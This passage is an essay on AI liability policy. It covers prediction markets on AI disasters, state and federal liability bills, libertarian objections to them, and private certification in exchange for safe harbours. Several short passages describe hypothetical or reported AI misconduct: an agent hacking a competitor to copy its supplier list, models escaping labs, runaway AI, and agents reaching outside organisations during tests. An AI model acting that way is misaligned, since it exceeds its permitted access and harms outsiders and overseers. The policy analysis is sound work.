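AI companies would have an incentive to manipulate such a market. Hanson argues that pushing a price away from the evidence attracts better-informed traders, who can profit by trading against the manipulator. He cites laboratory experiments in which manipulators did not make prices less accurate.

Cancelled trades weaken that defence. Suppose a developer prefers licensing and buys enough contracts in the strict liability market to raise the forecast from 9,000 deaths to 13,000. Congress follows the prices and passes licensing. The exchange then cancels the strict liability trades and refunds the developer in full, so the developer loses money only if the manipulation fails. The traders who sold to it, correctly believing that the price was too high, earn nothing. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a result by Othman and Sandholm that even a trader with no interest in the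 policy can sometimes profit by getting the worse option chosen.

A contract on AI deaths would also reward someone who caused them. Hanson thinks such sabotage is rare. The closest case he found was Roger Duronio, a PaineWebber employee who in 2002 bet $20,000 that the company's shares would fall and set off a logic bomb in 1,000 of its computers. The shares didn't fall, and he was soon caught. But one person might find it easier to cause an AI accident large enough to move a price than to make a large company's shares fall.

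### Disasters that leave no one to pay

Nobody can collect on a bet after human extinction, so a contract that pays out on extinction would be worth almost nothing however likely extinction was. Private bets on extinction have the same problem.

Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, gives a reason to care especially about the largest disasters. For many kinds of disaster, the chance that the severity S exceeds some level s roughly follows a power law:

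P(S > s) = ks^(−α)

Here k is a constant, and α determines how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. For deaths in wars, α is about 0.41, so wars that kill at least ten times as many people are only about 2.6 times rarer. If this pattern continues up to the largest wars, most expected deaths come from wars that kill much of humanity. When α is above 1, as it is for terrorist attacks, smaller events contribute more to expected deaths.

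The same number matters for Weil's punitive damages, which need about 1,000 warning shots per catastrophe to cover a harm 1,000 times the insurable maximum. If the cost of AI accidents followed a power law with an α of 0.41, there would be only about 17 accidents of at least $10 billion for each one of at least $10 trillion. With the α of 1.4 that Hanson gives for terrorism, there would be about 16,000. Nobody knows which α is closer to the true value for AI accidents, or whether they follow a power law.

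Hanson's chapter suggests building refuges, perhaps deep in a mine, where around a hundred people might survive and slowly rebuild society. In a conference talk that he summarised in *Refuge Markets*, he also proposed selling tickets to these refuges. A ticket gives its holder a place in a refuge on a certain future date. It becomes valuable before the disaster, while its owner can still sell it.

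Ticket prices also depend on interest rates and how rich people are. To correct for this, Hanson would build an equally basic but unprotected resort beside each refuge and sell tickets to that too. His indicator of danger is the number of resort tickets needed to buy one refuge ticket. *Compare Refuge, Resort* gives the example of a $2 million shelter that could keep 36 people alive for four years, with a cheap hotel on top.

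Tickets could also be valid only if Congress passed a certain law. If a refuge ticket cost 1.4 resort tickets under licensing and 1.2 under strict liability, traders would seem to expect less danger under strict liability. The correlation problem applies here too.

*Bets on an Extreme Future* points out that refuge tickets work only for disasters in which a shelter helps, people have time to reach it, and its staff still honour the tickets. They might work for an engineered pandemic but would work badly for foom, because an AI capable of killing everyone could presumably break into the shelter. If traders came to expect this kind of AI instead of a pandemic, the price of refuge tickets would fall while the danger grew.

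Hanson's futarchy paper suggests having officials estimate afterwards how close the country came to destruction and including that estimate in the welfare measure. Traders would then bet on near misses, which leave people alive to pay the winners. But officials would find the odds of destruction as hard to estimate as Weil's juries would.

### Assets that pay if robots take most jobs

Mass unemployment is easier to bet on than extinction because the winners would be alive to collect. In *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*, Hanson calls insurance against mass unemployment the most obviously helpful response to advanced AI, though he has not yet persuaded anyone worried about AI to set it up.

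Hanson suggests defining the event as a fall in the share of people in the labour force from above 35% to below 10% within ten years, before some deadline. A financial firm then takes shares in a global index fund and splits each into two assets. One becomes a full share if the event happens by the deadline, and the other becomes a full share if it doesn't. Workers buy the first as insurance, while investors buy the second at a discount and earn more than the fund's ordinary return if the event doesn't happen.

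If a full share costs $100 and the workers' asset costs $10, the implied probability is about 10%. This assumes the fund would be worth the same with or without automation. If investors expected automation to double the fund's value, a $10 price would imply a probability of about 5%. Prices for different deadlines would show when traders expected automation to happen.

Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 job against a 1% yearly risk would cost about $300 a year. At fair odds, that would pay out $30,000, or one year's pay. Replacing 20 years' pay would cost about $6,000 a year, a fifth of the worker's salary, before counting any investment returns. He suggests that technology companies could show their concern by buying this insurance for their employees. Unlike liability, it would give developers no reason to make their AI safer.

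### What people have tried

Decision markets have been tried in practice. In 1996, prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets showed that traders expected Bob Dole, the eventual Republican nominee, to win a smaller share of the vote against Bill Clinton than some other Republican would.

Cryptocurrency projects now use futarchy to govern themselves. The best known is MetaDAO, which runs on the Solana blockchain. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* reports that MetaDAO has brought in at least a dozen other teams. Traders bet on the price of a project's token if a proposal passes and its price if the proposal fails. Bankless' *The Beauty of Futarchy* explains that the proposal takes effect if the average price in the "pass" market is at least 3% higher than in the "fail" market. In October 2025 traders rejected a plan to sell $6 million of MetaDAO's tokens to two investment firms at a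 discount of about 30%. The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal* put the trading volume at just over $878,800.

This is encouraging evidence that people can run decision markets. However, a token's price is available within days, while the effects of an AI law might take decades to measure. MetaDAO also keeps human overseers. Blockworks describes six keyholders, any three of whom can remove or cancel proposals. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* argues that token markets need human reviewers because people can design proposals that raise the "pass" price without making the token more valuable.

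American law has been a larger obstacle to markets on public policy. Hanson helped design the Policy Analysis Market, which would have forecast events in the Middle East conditional on US policy. The government cancelled it in July 2003 after critics called it "terrorism futures". Hanson thinks refuge tickets might avoid gambling laws because they are claims on a real service.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission is the main federal regulator of these contracts in 2026. The Commodity Exchange Act lets it forbid contracts on terrorism or war that it considers contrary to the public interest, so a contract on deaths from an AI-designed weapon could meet more resistance than one on a model's test score. K&L Gates' *2026 Mid-Year Prediction Market Report* (2026) also describes researchers' warnings that governments, advocacy groups and large traders may use these markets to influence what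 people expect about elections or wars.

### Using the forecast

A forecast does not by itself deter a company from taking a risk. The AI company in the earlier example already knows that its yearly risk is 0.1% and still declines the precaution, so a market price of 0.1% would not change its decision. The price would deter the company only if it affected what the company pays or what the law lets it do.

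An insurer could use the market price to set premiums, or a government could use it instead of Trout's survey of experts to set a fee. But if the fee was the probability times $1 trillion, pushing the price from 0.1% down to 0.09% would save the AI company paying it $100 million a year, so the company could lose tens of millions on manipulative trades and still save money overall. Hanson would expect other traders to push the price back in order to win those millions, but they could do so only if they knew the odds about as well as the company did.

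Courts could use prediction market prices to calculate the damages Weil proposes. A price from the day a model was released would be evidence of how large the risk looked before the accident, and hindsight couldn't distort it. But someone would have to run a market on each important model, and the bets would have to be on disasters that people would survive, since otherwise no one could collect.

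Decision markets could also help design the liability rule. Congress could ask traders to forecast national welfare with the multiplier F in Hanson's foom formula set at 2 and at 3. The difference might be too small to show up in the prices, and futarchy's basic rule would then leave the law unchanged.

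## Liability bills from SB 1047 onward, and the libertarian case against them

Several legislatures have considered AI liability laws without first using a prediction market to forecast their effects. The bills vary in which developers they cover and what a victim must prove. None multiplies damages for near misses, which Hanson and Weil both propose.

### California's SB 1047

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations at a cost of more than $100 million, and some models that developers make by retraining those. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms":

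- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same amount of harm from an AI that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime for a person
- other harms of comparable severity.

The bill held developers to a negligence standard. A court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care could compare the developer's safety plan with those of its competitors. The bill gave the state's Attorney General the right to sue and left victims whatever claims they already had under ordinary tort law. The Attorney General could seek compensation, punitive damages on the usual terms, and a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for later violations.

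For a model that cost $1 billion to train, those penalties would have been at most $100 million and $300 million, which would have added little to the damages after a disaster. But the Attorney General could also have sought them when a violation created an imminent threat to public safety and hurt nobody. Hanson's formula would impose no damages in that case, because it applies only when someone is harmed. Developers would also have had to report some near misses, such as the theft or escape of a model, within 72 hours. And if a company had unreasonably arranged its subsidiaries to avoid liability, courts could have collected from the whole group, which would have made it harder for developers to deliberately become judgment-proof.

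Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He did not mention liability. A year later California enacted SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and sets civil penalties for violations, according to AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). An analysis for the California Assembly notes that amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which by itself is too little to deter a frontier developer.

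### Rhode Island's strict liability bill

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025) is closer to what Hanson and Weil want. It uses SB 1047's size thresholds, but makes developers strictly liable for injuries to people who weren't using the model. This liability applies only when the AI's conduct would count as negligence, a deliberate wrong or a crime if an adult human had done it, and when neither the user nor anyone who modified the model intended or could have anticipated that conduct.

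The bill in effect treats an AI like an employee, whose employer has to pay for negligence at work even if the employer hired carefully. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to find new suppliers, and the agent breaks into a competitor's computers to copy its supplier list. The competitor could sue the developer without showing that the developer had tested the agent badly. But if an AI doctor misses a tumour that a competent human doctor would also have missed, the developer owes nothing, because the AI met the human standard of care.

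Senator Victoria Gu, who sponsored the Senate version, said in a statement carried by What's Up Newp (2025) that it covers only accidental harms "that the user never intended". It would therefore apply to a runaway AI but not to a terrorist who used a model to design a deadly virus. A Senate committee held Gu's version for further study in March 2025, and BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025) lists it as dead from 20 June.

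A second attempt, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026), went to the House Judiciary Committee in February 2026. It drops the size threshold and the restriction to non-users, so it would cover a start-up that retrains a small model. But it is weaker than the first bill in one respect, because meeting the human standard of care becomes an absolute defence, even against an ordinary negligence suit. For example, if a company's AI driver were already as careful as a competent person, the people it injured could no longer sue the company for knowingly forgoing a cheap fix that would prevent half of its crashes.

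### The AI LEAD Act and Blackburn's draft

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a federal bill on 29 September 2025, as Stone (2025) reports in *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* treats AI systems as products, and defines them broadly enough to include a lot of ordinary software. Victims, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue a developer in federal court on any of four grounds:

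- It failed to take reasonable care in designing the system.
- It failed to take reasonable care in giving instructions or warnings.
- The system didn't live up to an express promise.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when someone used or misused it in a foreseeable way.

Only the fourth ground imposes strict liability. Harm includes physical injury, financial loss, reputational damage and emotional distress. The bill counts unexpected skills and behaviours as part of a system's design, so a developer couldn't avoid liability by saying it hadn't expected them.

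A victim who sues over careless design usually has to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. That could be difficult in the cases that worry safety researchers most. If nobody knows how to build a superhuman AI that reliably does what people want, the only safer alternative may be not to build it. The bill waives this requirement when a design is "manifestly unreasonable", but a court would have to decide whether that applied to an AI that every leading company was racing to build.

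The bill also lets victims collect from the deployer, the business that used the AI, if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The deployer can then try to recover the money from the developer, which won't help much if the developer is bankrupt. This would give businesses a reason to buy AI from solvent, well-insured companies, much as Friedman's shared liability would give rival developers a reason to watch each other. But a small business can't inspect a frontier model, and it could lose everything through someone else's mistake. Most deployers couldn't pay for a $1 trillion harm either.

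The bill had not become law by March 2026, when Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, put much the same claims into a draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. The draft runs to nearly 300 pages, and she had not formally introduced it two days after its release, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). It would add a duty to prevent foreseeable harm to users and a testing programme run by the Department of Energy, according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. Developers couldn't deploy an advanced system until they had met the programme's requirements, and those that refused to take part would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

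Guerreiro and colleagues first recommended this combination of compulsory testing and liability, but now prefer testing followed by approval. Blackburn's summary mentions data collection but no pass mark, so a developer might complete the tests, get alarming results and deploy anyway.

Two proposals followed in October 2026. One concerns hacking by AI agents (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The other would help third parties sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

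### Europe's withdrawn directive

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have kept liability based on fault, but made fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim showed that a company had breached a duty of care, and that the breach had probably influenced what the AI did, the court would have presumed that the breach caused the AI's behavior unless the company proved otherwise. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

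Kai Zenner, an adviser to Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, calls the withdrawal a mistake in an article for the think tank CEPA. He argues that victims can't prove their claims without a system's logs and documentation, and that developers use contracts to push liability onto customers, many of them small European firms. He thinks the EU's revised Product Liability Directive isn't enough, though it now covers software and imposes strict liability for defects. Member states have to apply the new rules from 9 December 2026.

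Calls for a new law grew in the autumn of 2026, after reports that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had reached outside organisations during tests. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said that Voss and fellow MEPs Brando Benifei and Kim van Sparrentak had pointed to gaps in the law. Product liability generally starts when a company puts a product on the market, so it may not cover damage done by an AI that is still being tested. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, says the existing AI Act is sufficient, but the fines it allows don't compensate victims.

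The withdrawn directive would have done more to help people with modest claims than to deter a catastrophe, because making claims easier to prove raises the chance that a developer has to pay but not the amount it can pay.

### Misuse of a general-purpose tool

Libertarians and other free-market writers oppose most of these bills. One objection is that a toolmaker shouldn't be liable for what other people do with the tool. Companies that fought SB 1047 compared their models to electrical wires, according to The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies*. The libertarian magazine Reason complains that the AI LEAD Act would charge AI companies for individuals' "odious misuse". The person who commits a fraud knows the plan and can abandon it. If the developer pays instead, honest users pay more for AI and the fraudster has less to lose.

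The developer may also know little about how people use its model. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2025) told legislators that one product can contain several models from different teams, and that the original developer has "little to no visibility or control" over what a deployer does with them.

*Principles for Product Liability*, an essay on a rationalist forum, replies that someone is certain to misuse a widely available product, so its maker can plan for that misuse.

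*Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* also points out that liability is not a ban. Its example is a steam train that throws sparks as it passes a farmer's field. A railway that had to pay for burnt crops could keep running the train if the trip was worth more than the crops, and would fit a spark guard if the guard cost less than the fires.

The comparison with wires is weak when the developer runs the model on its own servers, because the developer can refuse requests and look for signs of fraud, while a wire manufacturer can't stop a burglar from using its wire. The comparison is much better once customers have downloaded the model and can do what they like with it. It doesn't fit when an AI does something nobody asked for. The objection therefore has some force against the AI LEAD Act, which covers foreseeable misuse, and very little against H 5224, which excludes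 harm the user intended.

### Benefits that developers can't collect

Another objection is that developers capture only part of the value of AI, so making them pay for all of its harm would lead to too little AI. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations. Suppose a model is worth $10 billion to society, its developer would earn $2 billion of that, and the expected harm is $3 billion. Releasing the model would bring society a net gain of $7 billion, but a strictly liable developer would expect to lose $1 billion and so would not release it.

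Under negligence, a developer owes nothing if a court decides that the risk was worth taking. Ramakrishnan sees this as a reason to prefer negligence for general-purpose models, because it gives more weight to benefits to others.

This is a good argument, but a government that wants more AI could pay for the benefits directly through research grants or tax credits. Excusing developers from liability is a poor substitute because it is worth most to the companies that do the most harm. A developer with an equally useful but harmless model would gain nothing. Other industries also create benefits they can't charge for, and courts still make chemical companies pay for leaks.

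The objection is weaker for catastrophes, because developers already expect to pay for only a small part of the harm they risk, such as a tenth for the company in the earlier example.

### Open weights

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run and modify it. They can't monitor those users or recall the model, and they often earn nothing from each copy. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned in 2024 that SB 1047 would hold back open-source development. Strict liability would threaten it more, because each download would add a risk for the developer that lasted as long as anyone kept a copy.

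Supporters of SB 1047 answered on a campaign page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, that developers could still publish any model after testing it and reaching a reasonable judgement about its safety. The bill's shutdown requirement also covered only the copies they controlled. That is a fair reply for a negligence law, but under strict liability careful testing is no defence. H 5224 covers some copies that other people have modified, and the AI LEAD Act excuses the developer from strict liability only when someone else's substantial modification is the sole cause of the harm.

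Strict liability would probably stop rich companies from publishing their most capable models. People who fear catastrophe might welcome that, since nobody can take back a published model that turns out to be dangerous. Losing small published models would be harder to justify. H 5224's size threshold would have protected them, but H 8052 has no threshold.

### Juries as policymakers

In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, from his newsletter Hyperdimensional, former White House AI adviser Dean Ball describes an implicit "liability wall" around software. Tort law mostly deals with physical harm, and lawyers have struggled to define careful software development. Ball fears that breaking down the wall could halt the industry that has driven American growth for two decades. A reply to a reader on Hyperdimensional calls judges and juries "not very" well suited to increasingly technical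 decisions.

A jury also decides years after the event, with an injured person in the room. Its verdict becomes a rule for the whole industry that no company could have known in advance. An essay from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, uses the legal writer Peter Huber's phrase "litigation tax" and argues that lawsuits keep better products off the market. The Consumer Choice Center's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Gets AI Policy Wrong* calls the duty to prevent foreseeable harm, in an earlier outline of Blackburn's bill, "dangerously vague".

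Courts already use foreseeability in ordinary negligence cases. Lior argues in *Holding AI Accountable* (2024) that courts adapted tort law to the internet without replacing it, and that judges and juries can weigh safety against the needs of a new industry. A Lawfare article gives an older example. In the 19th century, people hurt by a product could generally sue only a seller they had a contract with. *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916) let them sue the manufacturer for negligence, and the American car industry kept growing.

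The reader who received the "not very" reply had drawn the opposite conclusion, that the courts' lack of expertise favours strict liability. If a court can't tell whether a laboratory's precautions are meaningful, the laboratory can always claim that it took reasonable care, and a negligence rule changes nothing. Under H 5224, a jury would mainly have to decide whether a person who behaved like the AI would have been negligent, which is much closer to what juries normally do. Ball's objection is stronger against the AI LEAD Act, because deciding whether a product was defective or had an alternative design is more technical.

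### Whether existing law is enough

Daniel Lyons (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute opposes special rules for AI in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*. He argues that general legal principles already govern harmful conduct, and that heavier penalties for using AI would deter adoption and favour rich companies over start-ups. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute takes a similar view. According to the institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, he thinks experiments should proceed unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that targeted laws should address specific abuses.

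Existing law already covers a lot. According to another Lawfare article, frontier developers owe a duty of care to everyone they foreseeably put at risk, including people they have no contract with, so they already have considerable liability exposure if their carelessness causes physical harm. But Weil expects courts in negligence cases to examine a developer's precautions, not its decision to build the system. General law also doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem.

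Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would use negligence for some AI harms and product liability, strict liability or new legislation for others, rather than a single rule for all. This seems sensible, since a chatbot that gives bad tax advice has little in common with an AI that escapes its owners.

Lyons's point about start-ups depends on the bill. SB 1047 and H 5224 would have applied to almost none of them. Even under a law without a threshold, a start-up has few assets to lose, so the threat of damages deters it less than it deters a large company, unless the law also requires insurance.

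Lyons and Ball also want different things. Ball is worried enough about the existing system to offer developers protection from lawsuits in exchange for private certification. Developers don't need that protection if courts already deal well with AI harm.

### What happened to small aircraft

Opponents of liability often cite American light aircraft as an industry that lawsuits nearly destroyed. Planes last for decades, so a manufacturer could face a lawsuit over one it built 40 years earlier. According to the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, its members' yearly liability costs rose from $24 million in 1978 to about $210 million in 1985. In 1986 Cessna stopped making small piston-engined planes and blamed liability.

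Congress responded with the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, which bars most lawsuits against the manufacturer of a small plane once the plane is 18 years old. Cessna resumed production two years later, as it had promised. The association's approximate figures for American output are:

| Year | Aircraft shipped |
|---|---|
| 1978 | 17,800 |
| 1982 | 4,300 |
| 1985 | 2,000 |
| 1994 | 930 |
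| 2000 | 2,800 |
| 2010 | 1,300 |

Liability costs per new plane rose from about $1,300 in 1978 to $100,000 in 1985, partly because manufacturers were building far fewer planes. At the 1978 level of output, the 1985 bill would have been about $12,000 a plane. Much of that bill was for planes already in use, and manufacturers would have owed that part even if they had stopped building new ones.

The timing also suggests other causes. Four-fifths of the fall in output between 1978 and 1994 had happened by 1982, during a recession with very high interest rates and expensive fuel. Buyers could also choose from thousands of durable used planes built in the 1970s, and the government had stopped paying for many veterans' flying lessons. After the reform, output tripled by 2000, probably helped by the 1990s boom, but it was still less than a sixth of its 1978 level. It then fell by half by 2010 under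 the same law.

Cessna's return is good evidence that liability can keep a company out of a shrinking market, but weaker evidence about AI, where demand is growing quickly. The closest parallel is with open-weight models, whose publishers also remain exposed to liability for old copies they no longer control. A legislature could copy the aircraft law and end liability for a published model after a fixed number of years.

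The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in 2012 that planes had fewer accidents after passing the 18-year limit. They attribute this to pilots and owners taking more care once they could no longer count on suing the manufacturer. This supports the libertarian view where users control the danger, but bystanders to a runaway AI would have no such control. The 1994 law also treats bystanders differently, since its time limit doesn't apply to people who were outside the plane when it crashed.

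### Hanson and the libertarians

Like others in this camp, Hanson dislikes licences and pauses. He thinks foom is unlikely, which would be a reason not to legislate under Thierer's test of a concrete, near-term threat, but he would legislate anyway. Like Ball, he doubts that courts can judge technical precautions, but he responds with strict liability and a formula, whereas Ball would keep more cases out of court.

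Hanson and the libertarians would probably disagree most about his insurance requirement. It would stop a developer from operating until an insurer agreed to cover it. Someone who believes in innovation without permission would count that as needing permission, and the insurer might refuse simply because it doesn't understand the risk.

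## Private certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposes that AI developers who let a private body inspect them be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Lawyers call this kind of protection a safe harbour. Most of the bills based on the idea call the private bodies independent verification organisations, or IVOs.

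Ball wrote the paper while he was a fellow at Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes private certification. Fathom later turned his proposal into model legislation.

### The terms of the trade

A legislature would create a commission to license the private certifiers. In a federal version, the commission's members might include the director of the government's standards agency, NIST, and people chosen by Congress and the President. The commission would check that applicants were competent and independent of the AI industry, but it would have no broad power to make rules. Each certifier would publish its own safety and security standards and audit the developers it certifies once a year.

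The certificate would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Ball prefers this to certifying models because developers change their models almost every week. Legal thresholds based on the computing power used in training also did not cover the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability in a later stage of training.

Developers could choose their certifier, or go without one and face ordinary lawsuits. Certifiers would therefore compete with each other and with the option of having no certifier. Weil expects that developers would typically pay the certifiers in such schemes.

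If a criminal used a certified company's model to defraud people, the victims could sue the criminal but not the company. The company would still be liable for its own use of its models. Ball gives the example of a model that escapes from a company's internal systems and harms outsiders, who could still sue. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply.

A developer could lose its protection in three ways. The safe harbour doesn't apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The certifier can withdraw it from a developer that breaks the standards. And if the commission revokes a certifier's licence, every developer with that certifier loses protection at once. Ball calls this rule a blunt instrument, but he wants it to give developers a reason to avoid certifiers known to be lax.

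Ball singles out misuse because he sees AI as a basic technology like the telephone network, and victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company. He also expects victims to sue whoever has the most money. A Chinese start-up built its AI agent, Manus, partly on an Anthropic model. If a business using Manus had hurt someone, Anthropic would have been the easiest target, however little it had to do with the harm. Ball adds that only about half the compensation awarded in American tort cases reaches the victims. That is a serious fault in a system meant to compensate people, but it doesn't weaken deterrence, because the company pays the same amount either way.

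The safe harbour would not protect a company whose AI went out of control inside its own laboratory. It is less clear whether it would protect a developer when a customer's agent does something nobody asked for. The developer could argue that the customer misused the agent by giving it careless instructions, and a court would have to decide. Rhode Island's H 5224 would make the developer strictly liable in this case. A state could adopt both the bill and Ball's safe harbour with little overlap, since the safe harbour mostly concerns harm that the user intended.

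### How much a developer would give up for it

Companies have no financial reason to join a voluntary scheme if its requirements cost more than the protection is worth. The company in the earlier example has a 0.1% yearly chance of a catastrophe and an expected liability of $100 million a year. If the harm would come from a customer who used its model to build a weapon, the safe harbour saves the company that $100 million. But if the certifier requires the $200 million precaution, joining costs the company twice as much as it saves.

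The company would still join if protection from smaller lawsuits and the certificate's value in attracting customers were together worth another $100 million a year. Ball thinks the certificate could be very valuable to developers that sell to businesses in regulated industries. If he is right, the trade would get the company to take a precaution it declines under liability alone. But a judgment-proof company won't give up much to avoid a lawsuit over a catastrophe.

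Ball suggests a variation that would keep the company's own money at risk in the worst accidents. The safe harbour could cover only accidents below a limit, such as $500 million of property damage. Above the limit, courts could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless victims proved otherwise, or the law could remove the protection.

### Regulatory markets

Ball drew heavily on a 2023 paper about "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield, now a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their version, the government decides what safety outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Every developer must buy oversight from one of these regulators but can choose which one and switch later.

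Because oversight is compulsory, the government doesn't need to offer a safe harbour to attract developers. The company in the example could avoid the $200 million precaution only by finding a regulator that didn't require it.

The government also needs a way to tell whether a certifier is doing well. Ball suggests that lawmakers could eventually set targets, such as for the number of incidents in which certified companies' models injure people or damage property. Such targets could work for fraud but would be nearly useless for catastrophes, because a certifier with five clients like the company in the example would see a catastrophe only about every 200 years. For decades, that certifier and one whose clients were ten times safer would both have records with no catastrophes.

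### Bills and laws

| Measure | Who checks the developer | What the developer gets | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | A private body accredited by the attorney general | A shield from tort liability | Failed |
| Connecticut pilot | Up to five approved IVOs | Evidence it can use in court | Law, starting in July 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Licensed IVOs | The audit is compulsory | Introduced in July 2026 |
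| RISE Act (federal) | Nobody | Protection when professionals use its AI | Introduced in June 2025 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Nobody | Protection from liability for the largest harms | In committee in April 2026 |

SB 813, which Fathom backed, was closest to Ball's plan. Weil expects similar bills to return.

Connecticut's version offers developers much less. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), an organisation that wants to certify AI models must say which risks it will check, what level of risk is acceptable and how it will measure the results. If a certified model injures someone or damages property, and the certifier was approved to check for that harm, the developer can show the certificate to the court, but the victim can still sue and win. The developer can't use the certificate in a case brought by the state's Attorney General, or if it acted recklessly,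 misled the certifier or ignored a correction that the certifier required.

The pilot ends in June 2030. Fathom reports that the larger bill containing it passed the Senate 32 to 4 and the House 131 to 17, and that Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

The FRONTIER Act, which has not become law, would make the largest developers hire licensed IVOs to audit how they manage risk and report to federal officials. It had support from both parties when it reached the House. Its sponsor, the Democrat Lori Trahan, had revised it by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the new version would let the government block dangerous models but would set no binding federal safety standards.

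The RISE Act, from the Republican senator Cynthia Lummis, would require disclosure instead of certification. A developer would have to publish technical documentation about its model, including the model's known limits. In return, if a doctor, lawyer or other professional relied on the model and it made a mistake, their clients couldn't sue the developer unless the developer had been reckless or worse. This makes some sense for a misread scan, because the doctor can check the AI's work and is still liable to the patient. It has little to do with catastrophes, which seldom begin with a professional advising a client.

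#### Illinois changes direction

Illinois bill SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, covers "critical harms", which means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI that acts without meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer isn't liable for such a harm if it didn't cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, published a safety protocol and a report on its tests, and followed the protocol before releasing the model. No outsider has to check any of this. A developer can skip the documents if it doesn't expect the new model to differ much in abilities or risk from one it has already evaluated.

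So the bill, unlike Ball's plan, would protect the owner of a runaway AI. Its threshold is also backwards for deterrence, because a developer whose AI did $900 million of damage could owe all of it, but at $1 billion it would owe nothing. Ball's variation instead reduces or removes protection in the largest accidents. For the company in the running example, SB 3444 would cut the expected cost of a catastrophe from $100 million a year to zero, as long as the company avoided recklessness.

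Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, reports that OpenAI supported the bill and that Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Weil told her that the bill's approach was "pretty indefensible". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said the bill set a very low bar for developers because intent would be very hard to prove.

In May 2026 OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". It said it had liked other parts of the bill and had said nothing about the safe harbor. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* notes that the sponsor had described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI".

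OpenAI and Anthropic then both endorsed a stronger bill, SB 315. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start in 2028, and auditors must pass a check for conflicts of interest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes Anthropic as at odds with OpenAI and other large technology companies over a Massachusetts Senate proposal that would require an independent assessment of catastrophic risk every four months.

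### Will certifiers be lenient?

Weil's main objection to private certification is that developers would choose and pay their own judges, as banks and other issuers of securities did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. An issuer could go to whichever agency would rate its securities highest, so agencies were under pressure to be generous. Competition among AI certifiers, which Ball counts as a strength, could have the same effect. Weil thinks a safe harbour makes the problem worse, because a protected developer gains only from the precautions its certifier asks for, rather than from every precaution that cheaply reduces the risk.

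Supporters of certification often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark appears on billions of products. People trust it even though manufacturers pay for its tests. Weil answers that UL earned its authority under a different arrangement. It began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, backed by fire insurers, who needed honest tests of electrical equipment because they lost money when buildings burned down.

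Weil argues that manufacturers' payments to certifiers do less damage today because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it could hurt, and they want a mark they can rely on. But much of the danger from frontier AI falls on outsiders. If a rogue model breaks into another company's computers, the victims may include neither its developer nor the customer using it. By the same reasoning, certifiers might be fairly strict about failures that business customers would notice, such as leaks of their own data, and lenient about the rest.

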